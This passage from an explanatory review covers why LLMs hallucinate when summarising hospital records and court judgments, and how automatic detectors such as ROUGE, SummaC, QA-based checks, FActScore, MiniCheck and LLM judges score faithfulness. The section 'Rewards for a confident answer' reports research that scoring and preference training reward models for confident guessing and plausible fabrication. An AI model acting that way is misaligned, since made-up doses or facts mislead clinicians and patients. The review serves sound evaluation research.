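Shi and colleagues tried the method with α = 0.5 on eight models and two collections of news articles. Scores on an automatic measure of factual consistency improved every time. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one collection and from 47.7 to 66.4 on the other. Gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, a model with extra training in following instructions. In one example, an obituary of an Irish actor named Lally, ordinary decoding produced "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and an age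 of 82. The method produced "Actor Lally" and no age.

A harder test used documents in which a random name replaced the correct answer to a question. A faithful model should give the name in the document, even though it is false. LLaMA did so for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and for 37.7% with α = 1. Since the model and documents were the same in both runs, this is good evidence that learned expectations caused many of the failures. But LLaMA still failed on most questions with α = 1, and all of these models are now old. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) applied the same formula to summaries written in response to a query.

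The method can't correct a misreading, because it further raises the probability of any word that the document made more likely, including a dose taken from the wrong line.

Some errors in legal summaries reflect patterns learned in training. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) tested summarisers on judgments from the Supreme Courts of India and the United Kingdom. One of them, LegLED, had been fine-tuned on about 2,700 US documents on civil lawsuits and their summaries. Its summary of an Indian land dispute attributed the judgment to the "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana", although Ludhiana is a city in Punjab. Its summary of a UK case said that Lord Neuberger, a senior British judge, had agreed to a court order barring him from further violations of the US Securities Act of 1933, which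 the judgment does not mention.

Deroy and colleagues think LegLED probably added US courts and statutes because it was trained on US data. Their best evidence is that they no longer saw these additions after fine-tuning the model further on Indian or UK cases. The US training summaries may have been faithful to their documents, since US lawsuits do take place in US courts. LegLED seems to have learned the usual wording of such summaries and repeated it even when it didn't fit the case. The researchers looked for errors in sentences that had scored badly on automatic checks, so their examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

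### What reference summaries teach

Some reference summaries contain unsupported material, such as the later amendments that the EU's legal experts mentioned. Fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing these additions, which it can do only by guessing because they are not in the document.

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this by cleaning the examples. They used records from a Boston hospital. Each source document was a "brief hospital course", an account of the patient's stay for other clinicians, and each reference summary was the discharge instructions a doctor had written for the patient. Two senior medical students compared 100 of these summaries with their sources and marked 286 hallucinations, not counting general medical advice such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed.

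Most of the 286 were probably not mistakes, since these doctors, like those in Dua and colleagues' study, knew more than the source contained. But a model trained on these pairs receives only the source and a summary containing things the source does not.

The researchers then removed or replaced the marked passages. They fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 2 on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They gave GPT-4 five original or five cleaned examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Each version summarised the same 20 new hospital courses, and the two students marked the results without knowing which model had written them.

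| Hallucinations per summary | Original examples | Cleaned examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 examples | 2.60 | 1.55 | Not tested |
| GPT-4, with five examples in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

After training on the original summaries, Llama 2 made unsupported claims at almost the same rate as the doctors (2.60 per summary against 2.86). Cleaning the examples reduced its rate by 40% without causing the summaries to omit more key facts. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported additions fell from 49 to 27 and unsupported statements about medication fell from nine to one, while contradictions of the source went from three to four. This pattern would be expected if the original examples had taught the model to add things but had not affected how well it read the source.

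Given an invented patient record, the version of Llama 2 trained on the original summaries produced a summary with an instruction to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that did not come from the record. The version trained on cleaned summaries instead produced an instruction for the patient to keep taking her medicines as before. Both summaries wrongly included an instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

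Twenty summaries is a small sample, and the number of errors varied greatly among them. If the two sets of Llama 2 summaries were independent samples, the difference of 1.05 would have a standard error of about 0.7, which is too large to rule out chance. Both sets covered the same patients, so a paired comparison might be more precise. The GPT-4 difference is six errors, which Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal.

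They also did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so their experiment cannot show whether training on the original summaries made it worse. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, made that comparison with a newer Llama model, whose errors rose from 29 to 57 after fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries. Together, the two studies are good evidence that reference summaries can teach a model to add content. But reference summaries can't be the only cause, because Llama 2 still made 1.55 errors per summary after training on clean examples.

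### Long documents

A court judgment may be too long for a model to read at once. The UK judgments in Deroy and colleagues' test set averaged 14,476 words, while the standard version of ChatGPT could handle only about 3,000, including its own output. The researchers therefore cut each judgment into chunks of 1,024 words, which made 15 chunks for an average UK judgment, had the model summarise each chunk separately, and joined the results.

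A chunk from the middle of a judgment may refer to "the appellant" or "the Act" without naming either, so the model has to guess or stay vague. Each chunk's summary also had a target length proportional to the chunk's size, about 77 words for a full chunk of an average UK judgment. Deroy and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in importance between chunks. It may also encourage padding in summaries of less important chunks.

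They ran a version of ChatGPT with a longer input limit on chunks of 8,192 words, so most judgments did not need to be split. Their scores measure the share of names and numbers in the summaries that do not appear in the judgments.

| Absent from the judgment | Chunks of 1,024 words | Chunks of 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|
| Names, UK | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Numbers, UK | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Names, India | 9.9% | 5.6% |
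| Numbers, India | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The longer chunks did better on every measure, which suggests that chunking causes additions, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the two versions of ChatGPT may have differed in other ways. The prompt also made a difference. When the researchers replaced the request for a summary of a set length with "Tl;Dr" ("too long; didn't read"), the share of absent numbers in the UK summaries fell from 6.7% to 3.5%, even with short chunks. Deroy and colleagues still used short chunks in most of their experiments because the resulting summaries were closer to the experts'.

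Even models that can read a whole document make more errors in some parts of a summary than in others. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examined how four models, including GPT-4o mini, summarised long documents such as medical research articles and US government reports. Hallucinations were most frequent towards the end of the summary, possibly because later words depend on more of the model's own writing. Asgari and colleagues found more major hallucinations in the plan than in any other section of clinical notes. The plan usually comes last, but it also leaves more room for guesswork than a list of symptoms.

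### Similar names, numbers and sides

A hospital record may list a dozen drugs, each with its own dose and frequency, and a judgment may cite dozens of clauses, dates and sums. The source itself can then make the wrong word likely. If the metformin note also listed another drug taken twice a day, the note would raise the probability of both "once" and "twice".

Deroy and colleagues found a clear example in the summary of a UK case in which the Serious Organised Crime Agency tried to recover money from a woman. A version of OpenAI's Davinci model gave the sum as £4.5m, which appears nowhere in the judgment. The judgment does contain US$2.5m and a reference to Clause 4.5 of a settlement deed. The researchers believe the model confused the clause number with the amount, which is plausible, but the output alone can't prove it. A check that only looks for "4.5" in the source could miss the error.

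Other errors in their examples are near misses of the same kind. ChatGPT reported sums of 26,500 and 27,000 rupees where an Indian judgment had 29,500. LegLED's summary of the land dispute included a judge called M. L. Mehta, but the judgment mentions only an advocate called K. L. Mehta. The confusions of left and right in the Berlin stroke reports are also errors of this kind.

A model can make mistakes even when the prompt contains the right information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. They point out that models read text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, got the correct answer, one, by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like this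 to the model being poorly suited to the task, rather than to a lack of facts. Confusing two doses in a long list could be a similar failure, but they did not test that.

Misreading may be the main problem in summaries by stronger models. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 hallucinated statements from summaries, in which 83% of the more capable models' errors came from mishandling the source and only 17% brought in an outside fact. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, by contrast, the students labelled 107 of the 114 hallucinations in machine-written summaries unsupported and only seven contradictory. The task may explain much of this difference, since discharge instructions normally include advice and next steps, which give a model more opportunities to add things. The labels also differ, since a garbled detail could count as "unsupported" in one study and as a misreading in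 the other.

Evidence that similar details cause errors still comes mostly from individual examples. A better test would vary the number of similar doses in otherwise identical records and count the mistakes.

### Rewards for a confident answer

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing, even when its chance of being right is tiny. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

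They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences. People comparing answers often choose the confident, fluent one over the hedged one, so training on their choices can reward a plausible fabrication more than admitting ignorance.

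Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

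This result matters mainly for facts that the document leaves out, because a summariser does not have to remember facts that are in the document. For example, discharge summaries usually say when the patient should next see a doctor. If the record mentions no appointment, the model can omit the subject, state that no appointment is recorded, or make up a likely one, as GPT-4 did in the San Francisco study.

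Kalai and colleagues accept that search can reduce hallucinations, but argue that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer. They add that search may not help with errors that contradict the prompt. However, they mainly analyse single questions that a model can answer or decline. A summary contains many claims, and a model can decline to make any one of them by leaving it out.

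If developers score summaries by how many words they share with a doctor's summary, a model may score higher by adding standard follow-up advice that the source doesn't contain than by leaving it out. Hegselmann and colleagues found signs of this problem. Of the five models they compared, one fine-tuned on about 80,000 doctors' summaries had the highest word overlap (43.8 on a common measure), and GPT-4 without examples had the lowest (38.3). But when medical experts judged how well summaries agreed with their sources, GPT-4 did much better than a version of the top-scoring model fine-tuned on fewer examples.

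The incentive to guess can apply even when the source is in the prompt. Its size is unknown, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare summarisers trained under different scoring rules.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Researchers disagree about whether models invent more when the subject is unfamiliar or familiar. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) assumes, without testing, that models invent more when they summarise scientific abstracts on unfamiliar subjects. Ramprasad and colleagues found more added content in summaries of news than in those of medical or legal texts, and suggested that models add more when they know the subject well.

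Recent studies of how language models work internally offer some evidence. A model processes text through a series of layers, each with two main parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, including from the document to the summary. A feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position. Many researchers think these networks store most of the facts a model has learned.

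In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama 3 model questions without any supporting text and kept the answers it gave consistently. They labelled an answer unfaithful if it conflicted with a correct passage. In some middle and later layers, more of the feed-forward network was active for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones. Reducing the activity of those layers made unfaithful answers less likely.

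This supports the view that stored knowledge can override a document. The evidence would be stronger if the main test had also shown the effect on faithful answers, since interfering with a network can make any output less likely. The full method, which added further training, improved faithfulness by an average of 6.17% on the researchers' own benchmark and by 54.63% on one built around deliberately false passages. Stored knowledge may matter most when a document contradicts something the model has learned well.

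*InterpDetect* (2025) describes earlier research in which hallucinations arose when a model's later feed-forward layers contributed too much stored knowledge and its attention gave too little weight to the supplied text. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that training a model to copy from its source reduced its reliance on stored knowledge. The paper concludes that this reduction, rather than better use of the source, made the model more faithful. But its measurements show that use of the source also increased, so they don't clearly show which change was responsible.

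In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prepared pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of the evidence and recorded how the model's internal state changed. When they added that change to a run with the altered evidence, the model's original behaviour returned in 81% of cases on average, compared with 34% for a control with no evidence content. This indicates that the evidence had reached the model's internal state in a usable form.

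That did not guarantee a faithful answer. Evidence affects the output through many small contributions across layers and positions, some of which can cancel out. Chen and colleagues found that the model followed the evidence only when these contributions gave the right word enough support at key points, and that stronger support could reverse a wrong choice. Likewise, the note in the metformin example affected the output, but not enough to make it faithful.

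There is also evidence for the unfamiliarity view. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) tested question answering after fine-tuning on specialist material. The model recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. About 40% of its answers also contained extra information from pretraining, so the experiment lends some support to both views. However, it tested memory, whereas a summariser has the unfamiliar name in its prompt.

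A model can also recognise a name without having the facts right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that internal activity in the Polish model Bielik differed for real and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, but the paper treats this signal as separate from factual reliability.

Results are mixed on whether larger models add more, as they should if knowledge alone led to additions. In the *HALoGEN* check, a small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 errors that introduced outside facts. But Seethakantha and colleagues counted 36 hallucinations for OpenAI's GPT-5, more than for any of the three much smaller models they prompted. Shi and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from context-aware decoding when the prompt conflicted with learned knowledge, but not when they summarised news.

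The two views are compatible if they explain different parts of the error. A model can only add what it has learned, so the added content comes from familiar material, and an unfamiliar detail in the document may fail to replace it. *ClashEval* (2024), which is consistent with this explanation, links whether a model follows an altered document or keeps its own answer to the model's confidence in that answer and to how far the alteration is from the correct answer. However, most of these studies used short-answer questions rather than summaries of hospital records or court judgments.

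The riskiest document may be one that looks routine but differs in a detail. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, an unusual question that some models may get wrong. A note that lists metformin once a day, where most list it twice, could cause the same kind of error in a summary.

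## How do automatic detectors decide whether a claim is supported?

Some automatic detectors compare a summary with a reference summary, and others compare it with the source document. They also differ in the unit they check, which can be a word, a name, a sentence or an atomic claim. An invented note of three sentences shows how much these choices matter:

- The patient is a 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes.
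- She takes metformin 500 mg twice a day.
- She stopped gliclazide 80 mg last year.

Gliclazide is another diabetes drug. Suppose a summariser condenses the note to "The patient has type 2 diabetes. She takes metformin 850 mg twice a day." The diagnosis is right, but the dose is wrong.

### Word overlap with a reference summary

ROUGE scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here, precision is the share of the summary's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the summary. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

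F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a doctor's reference summary says "She takes metformin 500 mg twice a day." A sentence that changes only the dose shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 7/8. A correct sentence in different words scores much lower.

| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes metformin 850 mg twice a day. (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
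| Her metformin dose is 500 mg two times daily. (correct) | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

One wrong word would change ROUGE-1 even less in a longer summary. At 235 words, the change is less than half a percentage point.

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a score that gives credit for similar meanings. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. The method pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. For a reference of *n* words, recall is

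recall = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> sim(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a word of the reference and *y*<sub>*j*</sub> a word of the summary. Precision works the same way in the other direction. This helps with "daily" and "a day", but "500" and "850" are also similar, since both are doses in the same position. If the seven repeated words each have a similarity of 0.98 and the two doses 0.85, the wrong sentence scores 0.96.

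ROUGE needs almost no computing and BERTScore needs little, but both need a reference summary that an expert has to write. No reference exists for a patient seen this morning, so neither score can work as an add-on in a clinic. Both also give one number for the whole text, without showing which words are wrong. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) reports that with one reference per news article, the correlation with experts' ratings of factual consistency was only 0.11 for ROUGE-1 and 0.09 for BERTScore.

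Researchers still use both scores to compare legal summarisers. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) reports them for Indian court judgments, along with two checks against the source. Gemma 2, a small Google model with extra training on Indian legal text, beat GPT-4 on ROUGE-2 by 32.0 to 21.2 and was almost level with it on a legal version of BERTScore. But only 48% of the names in Gemma's summaries occurred in the judgments, compared with 76% for GPT-4, so a ranking by ROUGE would have favoured the model whose names were less often in the source. The GPT-4 figures come from only 50 of the 468 test judgments. The reference summaries also quote the judgments at length, which puts a model that rewords them at a disadvantage on ROUGE.

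### Matching names and numbers

A simple check against the source lists the names and numbers in the summary and looks for each one in the document. If *V*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of names and numbers in the summary and *V*<sub>*d*</sub> the set in the document, then

precision = |*V*<sub>*s*</sub> ∩ *V*<sub>*d*</sub>| / |*V*<sub>*s*</sub>|

The numerator counts the items found in both sets. Deroy and colleagues' shares of absent names and numbers equal 1 minus this precision.

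The invented summary contains two numbers, the 2 in "type 2" and 850. Only the 2 is in the note, so the precision is 1/2 and the check flags 850. But if the summariser had taken the number from the gliclazide sentence and written "metformin 80 mg", the precision would be 1, because the check only tests whether a number appears somewhere in the note, not whether it belongs to that drug.

For the same reason, a name check can pass a summary that wrongly says lawyers were convicted. *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement* (2023) describes a ChatGPT summary of an Indian Supreme Court case about contempt of court. The summary named four people as the appellants and said the court had found them guilty and sentenced them. The four were the appellants' lawyers. All of their names are in the judgment, so a name check that ignores initials and full stops gives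 the sentence 4/4. A summary of the same judgment by one of OpenAI's Davinci models treated Deoria, a place, as the name of a language, and a name check would pass that too.

Name matching can also reject correct statements. If a note lists two daily 500 mg doses of metformin, it supports "She takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day," but the number 1,000 is not in the note. The result also depends on the program that finds the names, and according to the 2023 study, names in Indian legal documents are hard to identify automatically.

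### Matching medical concepts

Medical vocabularies help detectors recognize different words for the same thing. MedCAT, an open-source program, finds medical terms in a text and links each one to an entry in a vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. A detector can then treat "vomiting" and "emesis" as the same concept.

A detector built on MedCAT compares the concepts in the summary with those in the source. The note contains type 2 diabetes, metformin and gliclazide. The summary contains type 2 diabetes and metformin, so its precision is 2/2 and the detector misses the wrong dose. In the other direction, the summary contains 2/3 of the note's concepts because it leaves out gliclazide. This may be an omission, but a low figure is normal because a summary has to leave things out. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022)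 reports both measures for summaries of biomedical articles. For one summariser, about 62% of the named entities in the summaries were in the source, but the summaries contained only about 6% of the source's entities.

Concept matching detects an invented disease and can identify it, but it misses errors in how concepts relate to each other or to the patient. For example, a summary stating that a patient takes gliclazide would pass even if her record says she stopped it last year. MedCAT can also be trained to label context, such as whether a note denies a condition, but this helps only if the comparison uses those labels. Once the vocabulary and the trained program are in place, the comparison needs no LLM and little computing power.

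### Entailment between sentences

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can miss an unsupported claim when given a whole document and a whole summary. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, so *SummaC* splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair.

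For the invented note and summary, this produces a table with three rows and two columns. The entailment probabilities here are made up.

| Sentence in the note | "The patient has type 2 diabetes." | "She takes metformin 850 mg twice a day." |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is a 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| She takes metformin 500 mg twice a day. | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| She stopped gliclazide 80 mg last year. | 0.12 | 0.01 |
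| **Best match** | **0.98** | **0.06** |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest probability in each column and averages the results. If *E*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, then

score = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *E*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here the score is (0.98 + 0.06)/2 = 0.52. With the correct dose, the second column might also reach 0.98, which would raise the score to 0.98. The low value in the second column shows which sentence contains the error, but not which word is wrong.

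Averaging the sentence scores makes a single error harder to notice in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and the one with the wrong dose scores 0.06, the average is 0.89. A tool for doctors should therefore show the score of each sentence. The example assumes that the NLI model treats 500 mg and 850 mg as incompatible. If the model gave the pair a high probability of entailment because the other seven words match, no later step would correct the error.

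Keeping only the best match also makes the score sensitive to a single mistake by the NLI model. The other version of SummaC instead counts how many of all the probabilities in the column fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score for the sentence. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 artificial examples made from news articles. They acknowledge that a low score from this version is harder to trace to a particular sentence in the source. The 2026 study of Indian judgments used this version.

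Some correct summary sentences combine facts from several places in the source. "The 62-year-old takes metformin 500 mg twice a day" draws on the first two sentences of the note, and neither entails it alone. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) objects to comparing single sentences for this reason, and checks each summary sentence against the entire document. Long records may not fit into the model at once, so other detectors use blocks longer than a sentence. Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, cut texts into non-overlapping blocks of 320 tokens, and note that their detector cannot find inconsistencies that span blocks.

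Old entries in medical records can also make a wrong claim look supported. Suppose the note also had a line from two years ago, "She takes metformin 850 mg twice a day." The wrong sentence in the summary would match that line perfectly, and the sentence's score would rise from 0.06 to nearly 1, because the simple version of SummaC uses the strongest support anywhere in the source and ignores contradictions elsewhere. Legal judgments create the same risk when the court sets out an argument and later rejects it.

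### Asking the same questions of both texts

Question-answering methods turn a summary into a short quiz and check whether the source gives the same answers. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Select phrases from the summary to serve as answers, such as "850 mg".
2. Generate a question for each one, such as "How much metformin does she take twice a day?"
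3. Have a question-answering model answer it from the source, here "500 mg".
4. Compare the two answers.

The comparison in the last step can be crude. QuestEval, the method of Scialom and colleagues, uses the F1 score for shared words. "850 mg" and "500 mg" share one of their two words, so the wrong dose gets 0.5 instead of 0. If another question asks which drug she takes and both texts give "metformin", that question scores 1 and the average is 0.75. In symbols, the precision part of QuestEval is

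precision = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ<sub>(*q*,*r*)</sub> F1(*A*(*D*, *q*), *r*)

where *Q* is the set of questions generated from the summary, *r* is the summary's answer to question *q*, and *A*(*D*, *q*) is the answer from the source document *D*.

Fabbri and colleagues replaced word matching with a model trained on people's judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. They also gave a score of 0 to any question with no answer in the source, to handle claims the summary had added. For example, if the summary added "She gave up smoking last year", the question "What did she give up last year?" would have no answer about smoking in the note. Without the rule, the question-answering model could return its best guess, which might be a phrase that occurs in both texts but in different contexts.

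The rule can also penalise a correct summary. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, a summary of an article about Twisted Sister's last tour correctly stated that the band would perform two shows. The question-answering model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the sentence scored 0. When the model was forced to answer, it gave "Twisted Sister", and the score rose to 0.80.

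These methods check only the parts of a summary that their questions cover. Fabbri and colleagues got about three answers per summary when they selected only named entities and more than ten when they selected noun phrases, which worked better. Neither choice directly targets a word like "not". If a summary wrongly reported "She does not take metformin", the method might generate the question "What does she not take?", or a vaguer one that the source appears to answer correctly.

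QuestEval also generates questions from the source, weights each by importance, and tests whether the summary can answer them. This recall step can reveal omissions, which most of the other detectors don't check for. However, it tests only whether the summary contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. A summary that wrongly gives the metformin dose as 850 mg gets full credit for answering a question about the dose. QuestEval then combines precision and recall into one F1 score, so a low score could mean an unsupported claim, an omission or both.

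These methods are easy to inspect because the questions and answers show which words in a summary are inconsistent and why (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*). A doctor shown "How much metformin? Summary: 850 mg. Note: 500 mg" would know what to correct.

### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-level checking splits a summary into atomic claims, finds evidence for each and judges whether the evidence supports it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach by checking AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. They chose atomic claims because one sentence often mixes true and false statements. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims.

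If a text contains a set of claims *A*, its score is

score = (number of claims in *A* that the source supports) / |*A*|

The invented summary contains four claims: the patient has type 2 diabetes, she takes metformin, the dose is 850 mg, and she takes it twice a day. The note supports three of them, so the score is 75%. The list of claims shows that only the dose is wrong, which a single mark for the whole sentence would not show.

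The automatic version of FActScore has a language model write the list of claims. A search program then finds Wikipedia passages relevant to each claim. Another language model receives the claim and the passages, with the question "True or False?" A checker for a short clinical note can skip the search and supply the whole note.

The score rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps:

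- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- All claims are equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Biographies roughly meet these conditions, but medical records often do not. Clinicians disagree about inferences, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong age, and a hospital record may list several doses for the same drug. The score also does not measure omissions. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that was almost entirely accurate but did not explain how she regained her place in the line of succession and became queen.

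An accurate total can also hide wrong judgments, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. In the tests, the best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the score people gave each system. But for InstructGPT, which people scored at 42.5%, randomly labelling half the claims as supported would have missed by only 7.5 points. An accurate total may be good enough for comparing summarisers, but a doctor needs to know whether a particular claim about metformin is right.

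### How splitting goes wrong

The list of claims can itself contain errors. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied FActScore's splitting method to answers to patients' medical questions. One answer said a doctor might suggest a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. GPT-4o mini split this into claims that included "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", neither of which the answer stated. It also produced a claim about seeing a specialist that left out the condition.

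Careless splitting could also remove the condition from a dosing instruction. "Increase metformin to 850 mg only if the next blood test is high" would become "Increase metformin to 850 mg". A checker may then reject the claim even though the summary was correct, or accept it even though the summariser got the missing condition wrong.

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues wrote new instructions and medical examples for the splitter, which breaks text into claims, and gave it the text around each sentence. Their method extracted up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods. They also found that the final score varied considerably with the splitting method, the evidence and the model that judged the claims. A published score therefore means little unless the study reports all three.

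The search for evidence can also cause errors. In one example, the claim was that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off demanding physical work after the removal of a ganglion cyst. The judge labeled it "False" because the passages it received gave no specific recommendation, which does not show that surgeons recommend something else. Likewise, if a search of a patient's record misses the line about metformin, a correct dose will look unsupported.

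### Small trained checkers

Asking a large language model about every claim can be slow and expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a much smaller model trained only to decide whether a document supports a sentence. The model gives the sentence a score between 0 and 1, and treats the sentence as supported if the score is above 0.5.

The training examples teach the model to check every fact in a sentence and to combine information from different parts of a document. GPT-3.5 first split a human-written sentence into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. For "She takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day", these could be "Each of her tablets contains 500 mg of metformin" and "She takes two tablets a day". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences, which supports the fact, and another containing only one of them, which usually does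 not. The researchers made further examples by deleting sentences from real documents. They used about 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from an existing NLI collection.

This training addresses SummaC's difficulty with combined facts. It also reduces the need to split sentences, and splitting did not consistently improve accuracy in the researchers' tests. But without splitting, MiniCheck would reject "She takes metformin 850 mg twice a day" without showing that the dose is the problem.

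MiniCheck also labels both contradicted and unmentioned claims "unsupported". The wrong dose would get the same label as a true remark about metformin and vitamin B12 that the note does not contain. When MiniCheck has several documents, it counts a sentence as supported if any one of them supports it, so an outdated prescription could still lead it to accept the wrong dose.

### LLM judges

A general-purpose LLM can do the same job with a prompt instead of special training. It can read the whole note, judge a sentence or a claim, and explain its decision.

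The prompt determines what counts as support, as with the strict and lenient judges in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. Both judges should reject a dose of 850 mg when the note has 500 mg. They could disagree about a sentence such as "Her diabetes is well controlled", which a clinician might infer because the patient stopped gliclazide.

Some prompts ask for an overall grade rather than a list of errors. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a system for Indian consumer law, includes a prompt that asks an LLM to grade a summary's accuracy from 1 to 5. A 4 allows minor factual errors and a 2 means major ones, so a summary with one wrong amount could get either grade, depending on how serious the LLM rates the error. The prompt also compares the summary with a reference summary, not with the original case, so a correct detail that the reference omits could count against the summary, as it does with ROUGE.

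Prompting an LLM judge to give a verdict on each claim, with a quotation from the source, is more useful to a reviewer, who can check whether the quotation exists and supports the verdict. The judge's explanation alone offers less protection, because the judge generates text the same way the summariser does and can also make things up.

Some claim-level checkers use fixed rules instead of an LLM as the judge. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) split both the summary and the patient's record into short statements, then compare them using rules for numbers, negation and time.

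### What each check costs

Two studies give a rough idea of how detectors compare in speed and price. Laban and colleagues timed several detectors on the same graphics processor, using 503 news articles averaging 33 sentences each. *MiniCheck* gives the 2024 price of checking about 13,000 claims with different detectors.

| Method | Articles per minute | Price for 13,000 claims | What it can point to |
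|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 55,900 | Not tested | The unmatched name |
| SummaC | About 430 | $0.85 | The unsupported sentence, in the simpler version |
| Question answering | 23 (QuestEval) | $1.87 (QAFactEval) | The phrase and the source's different answer |
| MiniCheck | Not tested | $0.24 | The sentence, or the claim after splitting |
| GPT-4 as judge | Not tested | $107 | Whatever the prompt asks for |
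| GPT-4 as judge, after splitting | Not tested | $212 | The unsupported claim |

The choice of LLM affects cost as much as the method does. The same 13,000 checks cost $4.75 with GPT-3.5 and $165 with Claude 3 Opus. These models and prices are old, so the table is a better guide to which steps add cost than to what a hospital would pay now. For example, splitting sentences into claims roughly doubled the cost of using GPT-4.

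Long documents also affect some methods more than others. SummaC compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source, so a 500-sentence court judgment with a 30-sentence summary requires 15,000 comparisons, while a 33-sentence news article with a three-sentence summary requires 99.

### Turning a score into a warning

Someone has to choose the cut-off below which a score triggers a warning. The invented summary's SummaC score of 0.52 would pass with a cut-off of 0.5 and fail with one of 0.6. A higher cut-off catches more unsupported claims but also flags more correct ones.

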